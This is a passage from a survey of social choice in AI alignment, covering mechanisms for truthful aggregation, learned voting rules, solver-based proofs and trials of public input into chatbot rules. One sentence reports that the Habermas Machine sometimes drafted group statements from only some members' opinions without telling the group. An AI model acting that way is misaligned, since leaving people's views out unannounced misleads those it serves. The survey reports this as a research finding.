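An experiment tested the mechanism on Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups. In one task the groups wanted harmlessness and humour, and in the other they wanted different qualities in a summary. A group gained by exaggerating its size or preferences when there were no payments, but did best by reporting honestly when payments were included. The experiment covered only these two kinds of misreporting and chose from a fixed set of blended models, so it illustrates the theorem more than it tests it.

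Another weakness of VCG is that it guarantees honesty only if it finds the exact optimum, which is impractical when the alternatives are all possible texts. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) address this in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*. Their auction, MOSAIC, generates a limited number of replies and picks one at random, favouring replies that advertisers value and that the original model was likely to write. MOSAIC bases payments on this sampling procedure rather than on the ideal result, so honesty maximises an advertiser's expected benefit however few replies it generates.

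In 1,250 test runs, with 50 user questions and two invented advertisers per question, 20 candidate replies were enough to come close to the estimated optimum, but only when the model that wrote them was given a description of the advertisers. An advertiser can still end up worse off than if it had stayed out. Users have no bid of their own, and their only protection is the preference for replies that the original model would have written.

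VCG also needs participants to put numbers on their preferences. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses comparisons between outcomes instead, but assumes the mechanism knows how consistently each person chooses. Because payments measure value in money, a rich participant's mild preference can outweigh a poor participant's strong one. Sun and colleagues' payments don't work for Nash or maximin welfare, because neither is a sum of individual values.

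### Do annotators have reason to lie?

A single annotator in a large project has little influence. If the running example had 300 supporters of A and 200 of B, 101 of A's supporters would have to lie to make A win under Borda. They would need to coordinate and know roughly how everyone else would vote. Most contractors also have little at stake in how the finished chatbot behaves. But a department that will use the model every day has both a motive to lie and a large share of the vote.

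Companies whose models compete on a public leaderboard also have a motive to misreport. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) studies a mechanism that asks each company to rank its own models and uses those rankings to correct the leaderboard. A company may misrank its models to protect one of them from noisy estimates of the others. This incentive becomes small when there are many comparisons, but that is also when the mechanism is least needed.

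Whether an annotator is misreporting depends on what the developer asked for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgment, those who provide evidence about some fact, and those who have authority to decide on behalf of the public. An annotator hired to apply a company's guidelines misreports by giving their own preference instead. Strategyproofness in the usual sense matters most when annotators have authority to decide for the public.

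Quality checks may give contractors a stronger reason to misreport than any wish to influence the chatbot. Suppose a developer pays each of the five annotators a bonus for agreeing with most of the others. If three prefer A and two prefer B, each of B's supporters expects three of the other four votes to go to A, so both do better by choosing A. The vote becomes 5 to 0, and the data no longer show that two annotators preferred B. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proves a related result for a method that gives more weight to workers it estimates to be accurate. Workers can gain weight by always giving the answer they expect from the majority. In that proof, though, an "honest" worker who is 70% sure of an answer gives it only 70% of the time, so some of what the proof counts as lying is just giving one's best guess.

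There is little direct evidence on how often annotators lie to influence a model. Sun and colleagues simulated the participants in their experiments, as did Soumalias and colleagues. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators have no settled preference to misreport. In two RLHF datasets, they found inconsistent answers that were biased in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who sees a bias like this can't assume that anyone meant to cause it. Consistency checks can't rule out deliberate misreporting either, since a careful liar gives the same false answer every time.

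## Can a machine learn a voting rule, or prove that one has the right properties?

People designed all the voting rules discussed so far. A developer can instead train a neural network to pick a winner from a profile. The network is then a voting rule itself, but nobody has proved its properties. Computers can also prove that no rule satisfies every axiom in a given set, or that a particular rule does.

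### Turning ballots into numbers

If an election is fed to a network as ballots written out one after another, the network has a fixed number of slots for voters and can learn to treat the voter in slot 1 differently from the voter in slot 5. *Learning to Elect* (Anil and Bao, 2021) avoids both problems with networks that ignore the order of the ballots. The simplest of these networks works in three steps.

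1. A small network turns each ballot into a list of numbers, in the same way for every ballot.
2. The program adds the lists together.
3. A second network turns the total into a score for each alternative.

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the rule treats voters alike (*anonymity*) even before training. To imitate the Borda rule, the small network only has to turn the ballot A, B, B′ into the points 2, 1, 0. The five annotators' ballots then add up to 6 points for A, 7 for B and 2 for B′, and the second network picks B, which has the highest total.

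In *DeepVoting*, Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024) summarise the voters' rankings before giving them to the network. They use three tables, which record which alternative wins each pair, how many voters prefer each alternative in a pair, and how many voters put each alternative in each position. With ten alternatives, each table has 100 entries, however many people vote. A network can't learn a rule that needs information the table leaves out. The table of pairwise winners is enough for Copeland but not for Borda, the table of positions is enough for Borda and plurality, and no single table is enough for instant runoff.

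### Imitating a known rule

To teach a network an existing rule, a developer generates random elections, computes each election's winner with the rule, and trains the network to predict the winner. Anil and Bao did this with elections of up to 99 voters and 29 alternatives. Their networks had about 10 million parameters and trained on about 20 million elections. The table compares an ordinary network with a Set Transformer, which ignores the order of the ballots but can compare them with each other. *Maximin* elects the alternative whose worst head-to-head result is best.

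| Rule | Set Transformer | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100% | 100% |
| Borda | 99% | 95% |
| Copeland | 82% | 81% |
| Maximin | 80% | 75% |
| Kemeny | 94% | 76% |

The Set Transformer was still 99% accurate on Borda with up to 199 voters. On real preferences about sushi, films and puzzles, it matched each rule at least 98% of the time, probably because those elections were less close.

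Anil and Bao suggest using such networks as fast approximations to Kemeny's rule. But their Kemeny elections had at most ten alternatives, few enough for a computer to try every order. The experiment doesn't show whether the network would still be accurate with hundreds of alternatives, where a fast approximation would be useful.

With little data, a network may learn a different rule from the one it was trained on. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Burka and colleagues, who used at most 3,000 elections. With three alternatives and seven voters, the choices of a network trained on plurality winners matched plurality 86% of the time and Borda 95%.

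### Accuracy and axioms

A network can predict a rule's winners accurately and still violate axioms that the rule satisfies. Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained three kinds of network on elections with up to 77 voters and seven alternatives. One, trained on plurality, got 95.4% of the winners right. Plurality always passes their test of *neutrality*, the requirement to treat alternatives alike, but the network failed it on 19.5% of profiles.

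The test renames the alternatives in 50 random ways, and a profile fails if even one renaming changes which alternative wins. If the network's errors had been scattered at random, about 90% of profiles would have failed, so the errors must be concentrated in a smaller number of difficult elections. In those elections, the result can depend on an alternative's label. For a chatbot, the label might be a response's position in the order the model wrote them.

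Adding copies of elections with the candidates renamed to the training data didn't improve neutrality any more than adding the same number of new elections. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* offers two explanations for why accurate models can still violate axioms. Training checks one profile at a time, while many axioms compare the results of several. Some axioms matter only in profiles that are rare in the training data.

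### A penalty for each axiom

The developer can instead put the axioms into the training loss. Let q(y) be the network's probability that y is among the winners. Hornischer and Terzopoulou's penalty for violating Pareto optimality is

L(profile) = Σ q(y)

where the sum covers every pair x, y such that all voters prefer x to y. The five annotators agree unanimously only that B is better than B′, so the penalty is q(B′). If the network gives B′ a 30% chance, the penalty is 0.3, and training pushes it towards zero.

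To calculate the penalty for violating independence, the method shuffles each ballot at random but keeps two chosen alternatives in the same relative order, then measures how much the network's outputs for those two change. Another penalty applies if the network names no winner, which would otherwise be an easy way to satisfy Pareto optimality. Training minimises the sum of the penalties over random profiles and doesn't use an existing rule as a target.

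The table compares the best network with three known rules. It gives the share of 400 random profiles on which each satisfied an axiom, counting only profiles where the axiom applies. Stable Voting is a recent rule that uses majority margins to resolve cycles.

| | Condorcet winner elected | Independence | Average of five axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 95.5% | 37.2% | 86.5% |
| Copeland | 100% | 28.0% | 85.6% |
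| Stable Voting | 100% | 43.0% | 88.6% |
| Learned rule | 96.8% | 41.2% | 87.6% |

All four scored 100% on anonymity, neutrality and Pareto optimality. In a closer comparison with known rules, the learned rule disagreed with each one at least 9% of the time, so it is new. It isn't clearly better than the best of them, because a figure of about 40% from 400 profiles has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

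The learned rule's design guarantees its perfect scores for anonymity and neutrality, because the network averages the ballots and then averages its own output over every way of renaming the alternatives (120 ways for five alternatives). Its perfect Pareto score is only a test result, and no failures in 400 profiles is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.7%. The profiles in this test must also have had very few voters, since 20 voters with random preferences all agree on a given pair only about once in 500,000 elections.

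Penalties can also modify an existing rule. Matone and colleagues start with a network that imitates a known rule and penalise it for the *no-show paradox*, in which a voter gets a better result by not voting. They report that this makes the rules more resistant to the paradox while keeping them accurate. They also acknowledge that programming a rule directly is often better.

*Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) describes training a neural network against an attacker who alters ballots to change the winner. The network imitated Borda perfectly but matched plurality only 92% of the time. Training against an attacker can make manipulation less likely to succeed, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to any network that picks a single winner without using chance.

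### Learning to maximise welfare

A developer who assumes how people's utilities are distributed can generate voters, find the alternative with the highest welfare (total utility), and train a network to pick it from the voters' rankings alone. In Anil and Bao's tests with evenly distributed utilities, their Set Transformer picked that alternative 68% of the time, compared with 56% for Borda and 65% for the rule known to maximise average welfare. That rule can score lower than the network because maximising average welfare is slightly different from picking the best alternative most often.

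Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, show that under similar assumptions a much simpler rule is enough. They measure welfare by the *power mean*,

W = ((1/n) · Σ uᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

where uᵢ is voter i's utility. With p at 1 this is the average utility, as p approaches 0 it becomes the Nash measure, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the utility of the worst-off voter. For any fixed p, they proved that as the number of voters grows, the best possible rule is a *positional scoring rule*, which gives an alternative points for its place on each ballot. The points for k-th place are the average of (uᵖ − 1)/p, or of log u when p is 0, where u is a voter's utility for their k-th choice.

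Suppose three alternatives have utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, a voter's first, second and third choices are worth 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. These values are equally spaced, so Borda is best for average utility. For Nash welfare, the best points are 1, 2/3 and 0, which reward a second place more than Borda does. With these points, B beats A by 4 to 3 among the five annotators. A would win only if a second place were worth less than a third of a first place.

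A developer can publish three point values and anyone can check the count, which isn't true of a network with millions of parameters. *Optimizing Voting Rules for Social Welfare and Beyond*, by Armstrong, Kabra and Mattei, presents software that searches for the best point values for a chosen goal.

The theorem assumes that voters' utilities are independent and that no alternative is expected to be better than another before the vote. Neither assumption suits chatbot answers such as B and B′. When Armstrong and Mattei simulated voters who prefer alternatives close to them in a space, the best points were often quite different from those the formula gives. In one of these settings, though, Borda did almost as well as the best points.

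### Learning a welfare function from past decisions

All of this requires someone to choose p. Kanad Pardeshi, Itai Shapira, Ariel Procaccia and Aarti Singh showed in 2024 how to infer it from a policymaker's past decisions. Their method uses the utility each option gave each person, along with either the policymaker's welfare ratings of the options or choices between pairs of them. The number of examples needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of people, even if the judgments are noisy.

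Suppose an official who weighs two people equally prefers an option that gives each of them 2 over one that gives them 4 and 1. Then p must be below 0. If the official also prefers an option that gives them 5 and 1 over the 2 and 2 option, p must be above about −0.35, so the two choices narrow p to a small range.

The official might also be favouring the second person. An official who adds utilities but gives the first person less than a third of the weight would also reject the option worth 4 and 1. Offering 1 and 4 instead would distinguish the two cases, because this official would accept it and one who cares about equality would not. The method can recover both p and the weights, but it doesn't show whether either is fair. It also needs people's utilities as input, which comparisons of chatbot responses don't supply.

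### Proving Arrow's theorem with a solver

A *SAT solver* is a program that determines whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. In 2009 Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin proved Arrow's theorem by reducing it to the case of two voters and three alternatives, then checking that case with a SAT solver.

Assume that neither the ballots nor the results contain ties. Two voters, Ann and Ben, can then fill in their ballots in 6 × 6 = 36 ways. A compact encoding uses one variable for each profile and each pair of alternatives, which is true if the result ranks the first of the pair above the second. This gives 108 variables, with four kinds of condition:

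- *Ranking*: the three variables for a profile never form a cycle.
- *Pareto optimality*: if Ann and Ben both prefer x to y, the result ranks x above y.
- *Independence*: if Ann and Ben each order x and y the same way in two profiles, the result does too.
- *Non-dictatorship*: for each voter, the result differs from that voter's ranking in at least one profile.

Written out in full, these come to 320 short logical statements, and the solver finds that they can't all be true. It doesn't have to try all of the about 10²⁸ possible rules, because Pareto optimality and independence leave only six variables undecided, one for each way that Ann and Ben can disagree about a pair, and so only 64 candidate rules. The ranking condition eliminates all but two of these, one with Ann as dictator and the other with Ben.

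Induction extends the result to larger elections. Suppose a rule for four alternatives met all the conditions. If every voter ranks the same alternative last and we delete it from the result, we get a rule for three alternatives that still meets the first three conditions. If every such deletion produced a dictator, it would be the same voter each time, because any two sets of three alternatives share a pair. That voter would then be a dictator in the original rule, which has none, so at least one deletion must give a rule without a dictator.

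We can reduce the number of voters by making two of them always submit the same ballot, so that they count as one. It takes more work to show that we can choose the two so that the resulting rule has no dictator. A counterexample of any size would therefore shrink to one with two voters and three alternatives, which the solver has ruled out.

### Searching for new theorems

Tang and Lin's method needs a separate induction for each theorem. Christian Geist and Ulle Endriss (2011) removed this step for *ranking sets of objects*, the problem of how to extend someone's preferences between single alternatives to sets of them. This problem comes up whenever a voting rule can return a tie. They proved that for axioms of a certain logical form, any impossibility in a small case also holds in every larger case. A program then searched combinations of 20 axioms from the literature and found 84 impossibility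 theorems, some of them new.

A solver can also show that a rule exists. Moulin had proved that with four or more alternatives and at least 25 voters, every rule that always elects Condorcet winners suffers from the no-show paradox, in which a voter can get a better result by staying at home. Felix Brandt, Geist and Dominik Peters used a solver to lower the threshold to 12 voters, and turned its output into a proof that people can read. For four alternatives and up to 11 voters, the solver constructed a rule that always elects Condorcet winners and avoids the paradox. The theorem also applies to neural networks, so with 12 or more voters and at least four alternatives, fine-tuning can't remove the paradox from a network that always elects Condorcet winners.

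### Checked proofs and verified counts

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. In 2009, Tobias Nipkow used one called Isabelle to check two proofs of Arrow's theorem and derive the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from it, and he found gaps in published arguments. Wesley Holliday, Chase Norman and Eric Pacuit (2021) built a library for voting theory in another proof assistant, Lean, and used it to verify properties of *Split Cycle*, a rule that discards the narrowest majority in every cycle. These proofs cover every possible profile, unlike the test scores for learned rules.

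Even a correct voting rule can give the wrong result if the program that implements it has an error. Andrew Conway and colleagues found such an error in the software that counted the 2012 local elections in New South Wales, Australia. The counting method was partly random, and they calculated that the error had cut one council candidate's chance of winning a seat from 91% to about 10%. The candidate narrowly lost, and the electoral commission later corrected the software.

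Dirk Pattinson and Mukesh Tiwari (2017) used the proof assistant Coq to produce a program for the Schulze rule and prove it correct. The program also prints evidence for each result. For a winner, this includes a chain of majorities to each rival and proof that no chain from that rival back to the winner is stronger. Anyone can check this evidence with a simpler program of their own, without trusting the original software or the computer that ran it.

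### What a proof can cover in AI training

If a jury ranks responses and a verified program merges the rankings, the developer knows the merged ranking follows the chosen rule. The proof doesn't show whether the jury represents the users, whether its members were honest, or whether B′ should have been on the ballot.

A developer can also prove that a learned rule has some properties. With five voters and three alternatives there are only 7,776 profiles, so running the network on all of them can establish whether it satisfies an axiom in elections of that size. For larger elections, a short verified program can make the final choice. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise limits the network's choice to alternatives that no other alternative beats unanimously. The combined rule then satisfies the Condorcet condition and Pareto optimality whatever the network does, though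 it could still violate other axioms.

According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, there is still no general way to certify that a learned rule satisfies an axiom. The paper's discussion of learned auctions shows why tests alone can mislead. Developers test whether bidders can gain by lying by running a program that searches for profitable lies. If the search is too weak to find them, the auction appears strategyproof until a stronger search does.

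Proving that a neural reward model satisfies an axiom like Pareto optimality is even harder. The axiom concerns how people's preferences determine a result, and those preferences are used during training, so a proof would have to cover the training process for every possible set of judgments. Verifying the vote count isn't enough, because a reward model trained on the count's output can still violate a unanimous preference.

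*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the deployed AI system as a social choice function and judging it by axioms. Some axioms, such as independence, compare the results of different profiles. Testing one directly would mean changing some of the annotators' preferences, retraining the system and comparing its answers. Hornischer and Terzopoulou could check 256 altered profiles for each pair of a winner and a loser because their network computes an election result in a fraction of a second, but a chatbot would have to be retrained for each altered profile.

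## What happened when such rules were applied to real people's judgments?

Since about 2016, researchers have used algorithms to combine people's moral judgments on questions ranging from organ donation to chatbot behaviour. Most of these projects were research trials that tested only one rule. AI companies have also asked the public how their models should behave, but company staff decided which answers to act on.

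### Cars and kidneys

The largest trial used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors judged which outcome was better in crashes a self-driving car could not avoid. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 of these comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. Their system models each person's utility for an outcome as a weighted sum of features, such as the number, age and species of the victims, plus random noise. It averages everyone's weights to get a single model of society. When a car faces a new dilemma, this model predicts how people would rank the options, and an aggregation rule picks one.

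The choice of rule makes almost no difference at that point. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the option with the highest average utility wins, or ties for first, under any rule that treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike and never penalises an alternative for gaining support, such as plurality, Borda or Copeland. To see why, suppose the model gives x a higher average utility than y. Any ranking with x above y is then at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. If the two rankings were always equally likely, a rule that treats alternatives alike would have to treat x and y alike. Any difference in likelihood is extra support for x, so the rule can't choose y and reject x.

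This doesn't show that voting rules agree on real people's judgments. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) finds that few rules meet similar conditions on ordinary profiles, but many do on profiles generated by models of this kind. Here, averaging settles most of the disagreement before the vote. In the earlier case, three of five annotators prefer A to B, but B's average rating is 0.6 points higher. The model therefore predicts that 73% of people prefer B, and every rule covered by the theorem elects B.

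The model also guarantees that removing losing options never changes the Borda winner, so the problem that B′ caused in the running example cannot arise. But this is because the model gives each option independent noise, even if one option is nearly a copy of another.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) studied kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. The researchers recruited 289 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online piecework. Each participant saw all 28 pairs that can be made from eight imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should get a kidney. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the 8,092 choices.

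| Age | Drinks alcohol | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rarely | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rarely | Cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Often | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rarely | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Often | Cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rarely | Cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Often | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
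| 70 | Often | Cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The two right-hand columns give the same order, as the theorem linking Bradley–Terry to Borda requires when everyone compares every pair. A second version of the model gave each of the three attributes its own weight. In the published table, its scores for neighbouring patients seem to be swapped. Under this model, the score for two disadvantages must equal the product of the scores for each alone, and the printed scores do not. Once the swaps are corrected, both versions rank the patients identically.

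The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants and uses the scores only to break ties. Freedman and colleagues limited it because they had never asked participants to choose between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another. In 20 simulations of five years each, about 62% of patients found a match whether or not the algorithm used the scores. When it did, the most preferred kind of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the least preferred. Nearly all of the effect was on patients whose blood types made them hard to match.

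Noothigattu and colleagues objected to using the scores as measures of benefit, because people preferring a young patient to an old one 90% of the time doesn't mean that saving the young one is worth nine times as much. But the matches hardly changed when Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. A different voting rule would therefore matter only if it changed the order, and they didn't test any other rule on the survey answers. They also advised against using the results in a real exchange without involving patients, doctors and other affected people.

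### A vote among a food charity's stakeholders

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food to organisations that can use it. About two dozen donors, volunteers, staff and people from recipient organisations each helped build a model of how they would choose a recipient, based on features such as travel time, local poverty and how recently the recipient had last received food.

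When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks the possible recipients. The Borda rule combines these rankings into one list, and a dispatcher sees the recipients at the top. The participants decided how much each group's vote should count, and gave the charity's staff the most weight.

The team chose Borda because the votes are predictions and contain errors, and some of the same researchers had proved that Borda withstands random errors better than rules that satisfy pairwise majority consistency. This is a good argument for Borda in any system that simulates its voters, provided the errors are random and the models don't consistently misjudge one group.

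When the researchers replayed past donations, the algorithm sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making journeys longer. But the replay did not compare Borda with another rule, and any method that considered every recipient each time might have produced much of the improvement.

### Principles and statements for a whole group

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 American adults to help write principles for a chatbot in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They used Polis, an online tool where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on statements from others. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

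Polis sorted the voters into two groups by how they voted. The researchers then ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the share of one group that agrees with a statement by the share of the other group that agrees. Suppose one group has 60 members and the other has 40. If all of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 64% support overall but scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. A statement that 60% of each group agrees with has 60% support overall but ranks higher, with a score of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

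The researchers rewrote the chosen statements as principles, then trained one model on them and another on principles written at Anthropic. About half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped. The two models did equally well on language and maths tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social stereotype.

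No third model was trained on principles chosen by simple approval, so the trial can't show whether group-aware consensus affected the chatbot. The difference in bias may also come from how the two lists were worded.

*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that writes group statements and whose data appeared earlier in the tests of reward models. Each member of a group, usually of five people, writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The Schulze rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winning draft. The members criticise that draft, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

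More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. Like the pilot of generative social choice, the study mainly compared ways of writing statements, not ways of counting votes.

In groups this small, many rules would choose the same statement. Even if five people ranked four statements at random, there would be a Condorcet winner about 86% of the time, and Schulze, ranked pairs and Copeland would all elect it, though Borda might not.

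Who takes part can matter more. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, the system sometimes wrote a statement from only some members' opinions, without telling the group. Members whose opinions were left out were more likely to disagree with it.

### What AI developers have adopted

Two developers have let public input influence the written rules for their deployed models. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights, drawn from the Collective Constitutional AI research, to the list it used to train Claude 3. OpenAI has gone further with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The company says pilot studies with about 1,000 people directly informed some changes to an early 2025 version.

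In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. The company then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

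The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it read the Spec, and this may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'.

Researchers, and in a parallel process a reasoning model, looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers, rather than a voting rule, decided which to adopt, which to postpone and which to reject on grounds of principle or practicality. They were less willing to change the most important rules. The company didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

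One reasonable argument for such a review is that the participants judged answers one at a time, so someone who approved of a persuasive political message may not have thought about a chatbot sending it to millions of people. But the review meant that the company made the final decision and the public was only consulted.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released further data from this project in *CoVal*. Participants rated written criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. One scoring method adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets, where each weight is the criterion's average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average therefore counts for 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one person adds and rates at 10 counts for 10 × 1 = 10, because nobody else sees it and so nobody else can rate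 it.

A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views in the group. The two versions still ordered about 90% of pairs of answers the same way. In a follow-up with 982 people, each version matched the crowd's ranking on about three quarters of the pairs. The researchers produced the crowd's ranking by averaging each answer's position across participants. This is the Borda rule, though they don't call it that. They note that other ways of combining the data would give different scores, but they don't compare the Borda ranking with any other.

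OpenAI has since said it is still investing in this kind of public feedback. None of these accounts describes a developer using an explicit voting rule to decide how a released chatbot behaves. The rules in use are mostly Borda and Copeland, which Halpern and colleagues identify as implicit in ordinary training.

### Different rules on the same judgments

One recent study, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), compares rules on real data. It asks which options a society should accept as tolerable, rather than which is best. Each voter ranks the options and says which ones they find acceptable. The rule returns every option that receives *collective consent*, which may be all of them or none.

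They propose a rule for each of three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a decisively better option is available.

- The *majority threshold* accepts whatever at least half of the voters accept.
- The *disapproval veto core* lets a group block an option that all its members find unacceptable, if the share of options they all prefer to it is more than one minus the group's share of the voters.
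- The *disapproval Smith set* compares options in pairs, mainly by counting the voters who accept one and reject the other. If everybody accepts at least one option, only such options remain.

Suppose there are four answers, and 30% of annotators find one of them unacceptable and rank it last. They prefer 75% of the answers to it, which is more than the required 70%, so they can block it. The majority threshold would accept the same answer if everyone else found it acceptable. Conversely, the veto core can accept an answer that most people reject. If those people don't agree on which answers are better, there may be no group that can block it.

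Dong and colleagues' main proposal, the *approval-weighted veto core*, fixes this by dividing the size of the blocking group by the number of people who accept the option, rather than by the total number of voters. In the original veto core, a fifth of the voters can always block the fifth of the options they like least. The weighted version lets them block a quarter, and a group close to half the voters can block nearly everything.

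The table shows how often each rule failed in 319 cases from the CoVal data, in which people ranked four answers and could mark any as unacceptable.

| Rule | Accepted an answer that most people rejected | Accepted an answer that the veto core would block |
|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 0 | 50 |
| Veto core | 52 | 0 |
| Smith set | 7 | 0 |
| Weighted veto core | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted veto core, then Smith set | 0 | 0 |

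In 175 of the 319 cases, there was at least one answer that everyone accepted. The first, second and fourth rules in the table each also accepted, in at least 132 of those 175 cases, an answer that somebody had rejected. The two rules that use the Smith set never did so in these cases.

The choice of rule therefore changed which answers passed in a large share of real cases. The definitions of the rules guarantee nearly all of the zeros, but the data show how often the rules conflict. In about one case in six, a majority vote admitted an answer that a minority had good grounds to block.

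Kidney allocation and the Moral Machine gave similar results, but the evidence there is weaker because participants never said what they found acceptable. Dong and colleagues inferred it from models of the participants' preferences. Dong and colleagues also assume that everyone reports honestly. The Smith set is vulnerable to dishonest reports because, whenever one answer has no objectors, a single person can remove any other answer by marking it unacceptable. Nobody has trained a chatbot on the results of these rules, so it is unknown how much of the difference would remain after training.

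### Choices made before the vote

In his 2020 paper on social choice ethics, Baum calls the first two decisions that designers face *standing* (whose views count) and *measurement* (how to find out what those views are). He argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the AI system, because a system meant to follow society's views must first be told whose views to look for. He adds that people who reject social choice as a basis for machine ethics face similar questions, such as whether future generations count.

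The trials differed in whose judgments they counted. The Moral Machine included anyone who visited its website, the kidney study included online workers, and OpenAI included people who could read English. 412 Food Rescue came closest to including the people its decisions affected, but its participants still had to decide how much weight to give each group's vote. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people could elect representatives or pass their vote to someone they trust. They also point out that small children and animals would need someone to speak for them.

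The choice of which characteristics a survey covers can settle a result before anyone applies a voting rule. Before the main kidney survey, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 other people to name characteristics that should or should not affect who gets a kidney. Eight characteristics had more supporters than opponents. The researchers kept the three that people mentioned most often: age, health problems linked to behaviour, and general health. They dropped having dependents, which 18 people supported and 5 opposed, so no rule applied to the later survey could have given a patient priority for having children.

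The wording of the instructions also mattered. They gave age as an example, and 80 people named it. Only 9 mentioned criminal records, but Freedman and colleagues suspect that more would have said yes if asked about them directly.

The same problem affects chatbot data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers language models give. If people can choose only between cautious, balanced answers, those who want a blunt one can't show it, and voters will appear to agree more than they do.

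### Do people give the same answer twice?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks, varying only the order of the questions. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. They did so more often when they found the choice difficult or took longer to make it.

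This instability matters most for small groups. If five judges split 3 to 2 and each has a 14% chance of giving the opposite answer next time, a repeat vote would reverse the majority about 28% of the time. In a large population split 60–40, the same instability would shrink the majority to about 57% but rarely reverse it.

Systems like the food charity's are more exposed to changes in people's answers, since they build a model of each person from answers given over a short period. The model may learn a passing mood and repeat it in every later vote. A developer could ask the same questions on different days and let people say they can't decide. But this doesn't settle which answer to use when someone changes their mind after careful thought, though the later one may be better.

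### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers shouldn't be collecting preferences. In their view, people often construct preferences on the spot from deeper values, a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it, and some values can't be traded off on a single scale. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as those for a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards.

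Participants in the kidney study gave lower priority to patients who used to drink heavily. This may be a moral view that a kidney exchange should respect. But it might also be that a fair system for allocating organs doesn't punish people for past habits, whatever a survey shows. In that case, a better voting rule wouldn't make the system fair, because it would only reflect the participants' unfair preference more accurately.

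A defender of social choice can reply that people disagree about standards too. Someone has to decide whether past drinking may count, probably by a vote if negotiation fails. The discursive dilemma shows that voting on standards is no easier than voting on outcomes. Social choice theory covers both preferences and judgments about what is true or right.

The reply is right that standards don't remove the need for a procedure, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. The same person may answer "Which answer do you prefer?" and "Which answer should an assistant give to everyone?" differently, and most of the data used to train reward models come from questions closer to the first. Some of the trials did ask about standards. Freedman and colleagues asked which characteristics ought to count before they asked about patients, and the CoVal participants rated criteria as well as answers. Recording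 people's reasons at least lets a developer see when a popular answer rests on a prejudice.

### Does a fair count make the result legitimate?

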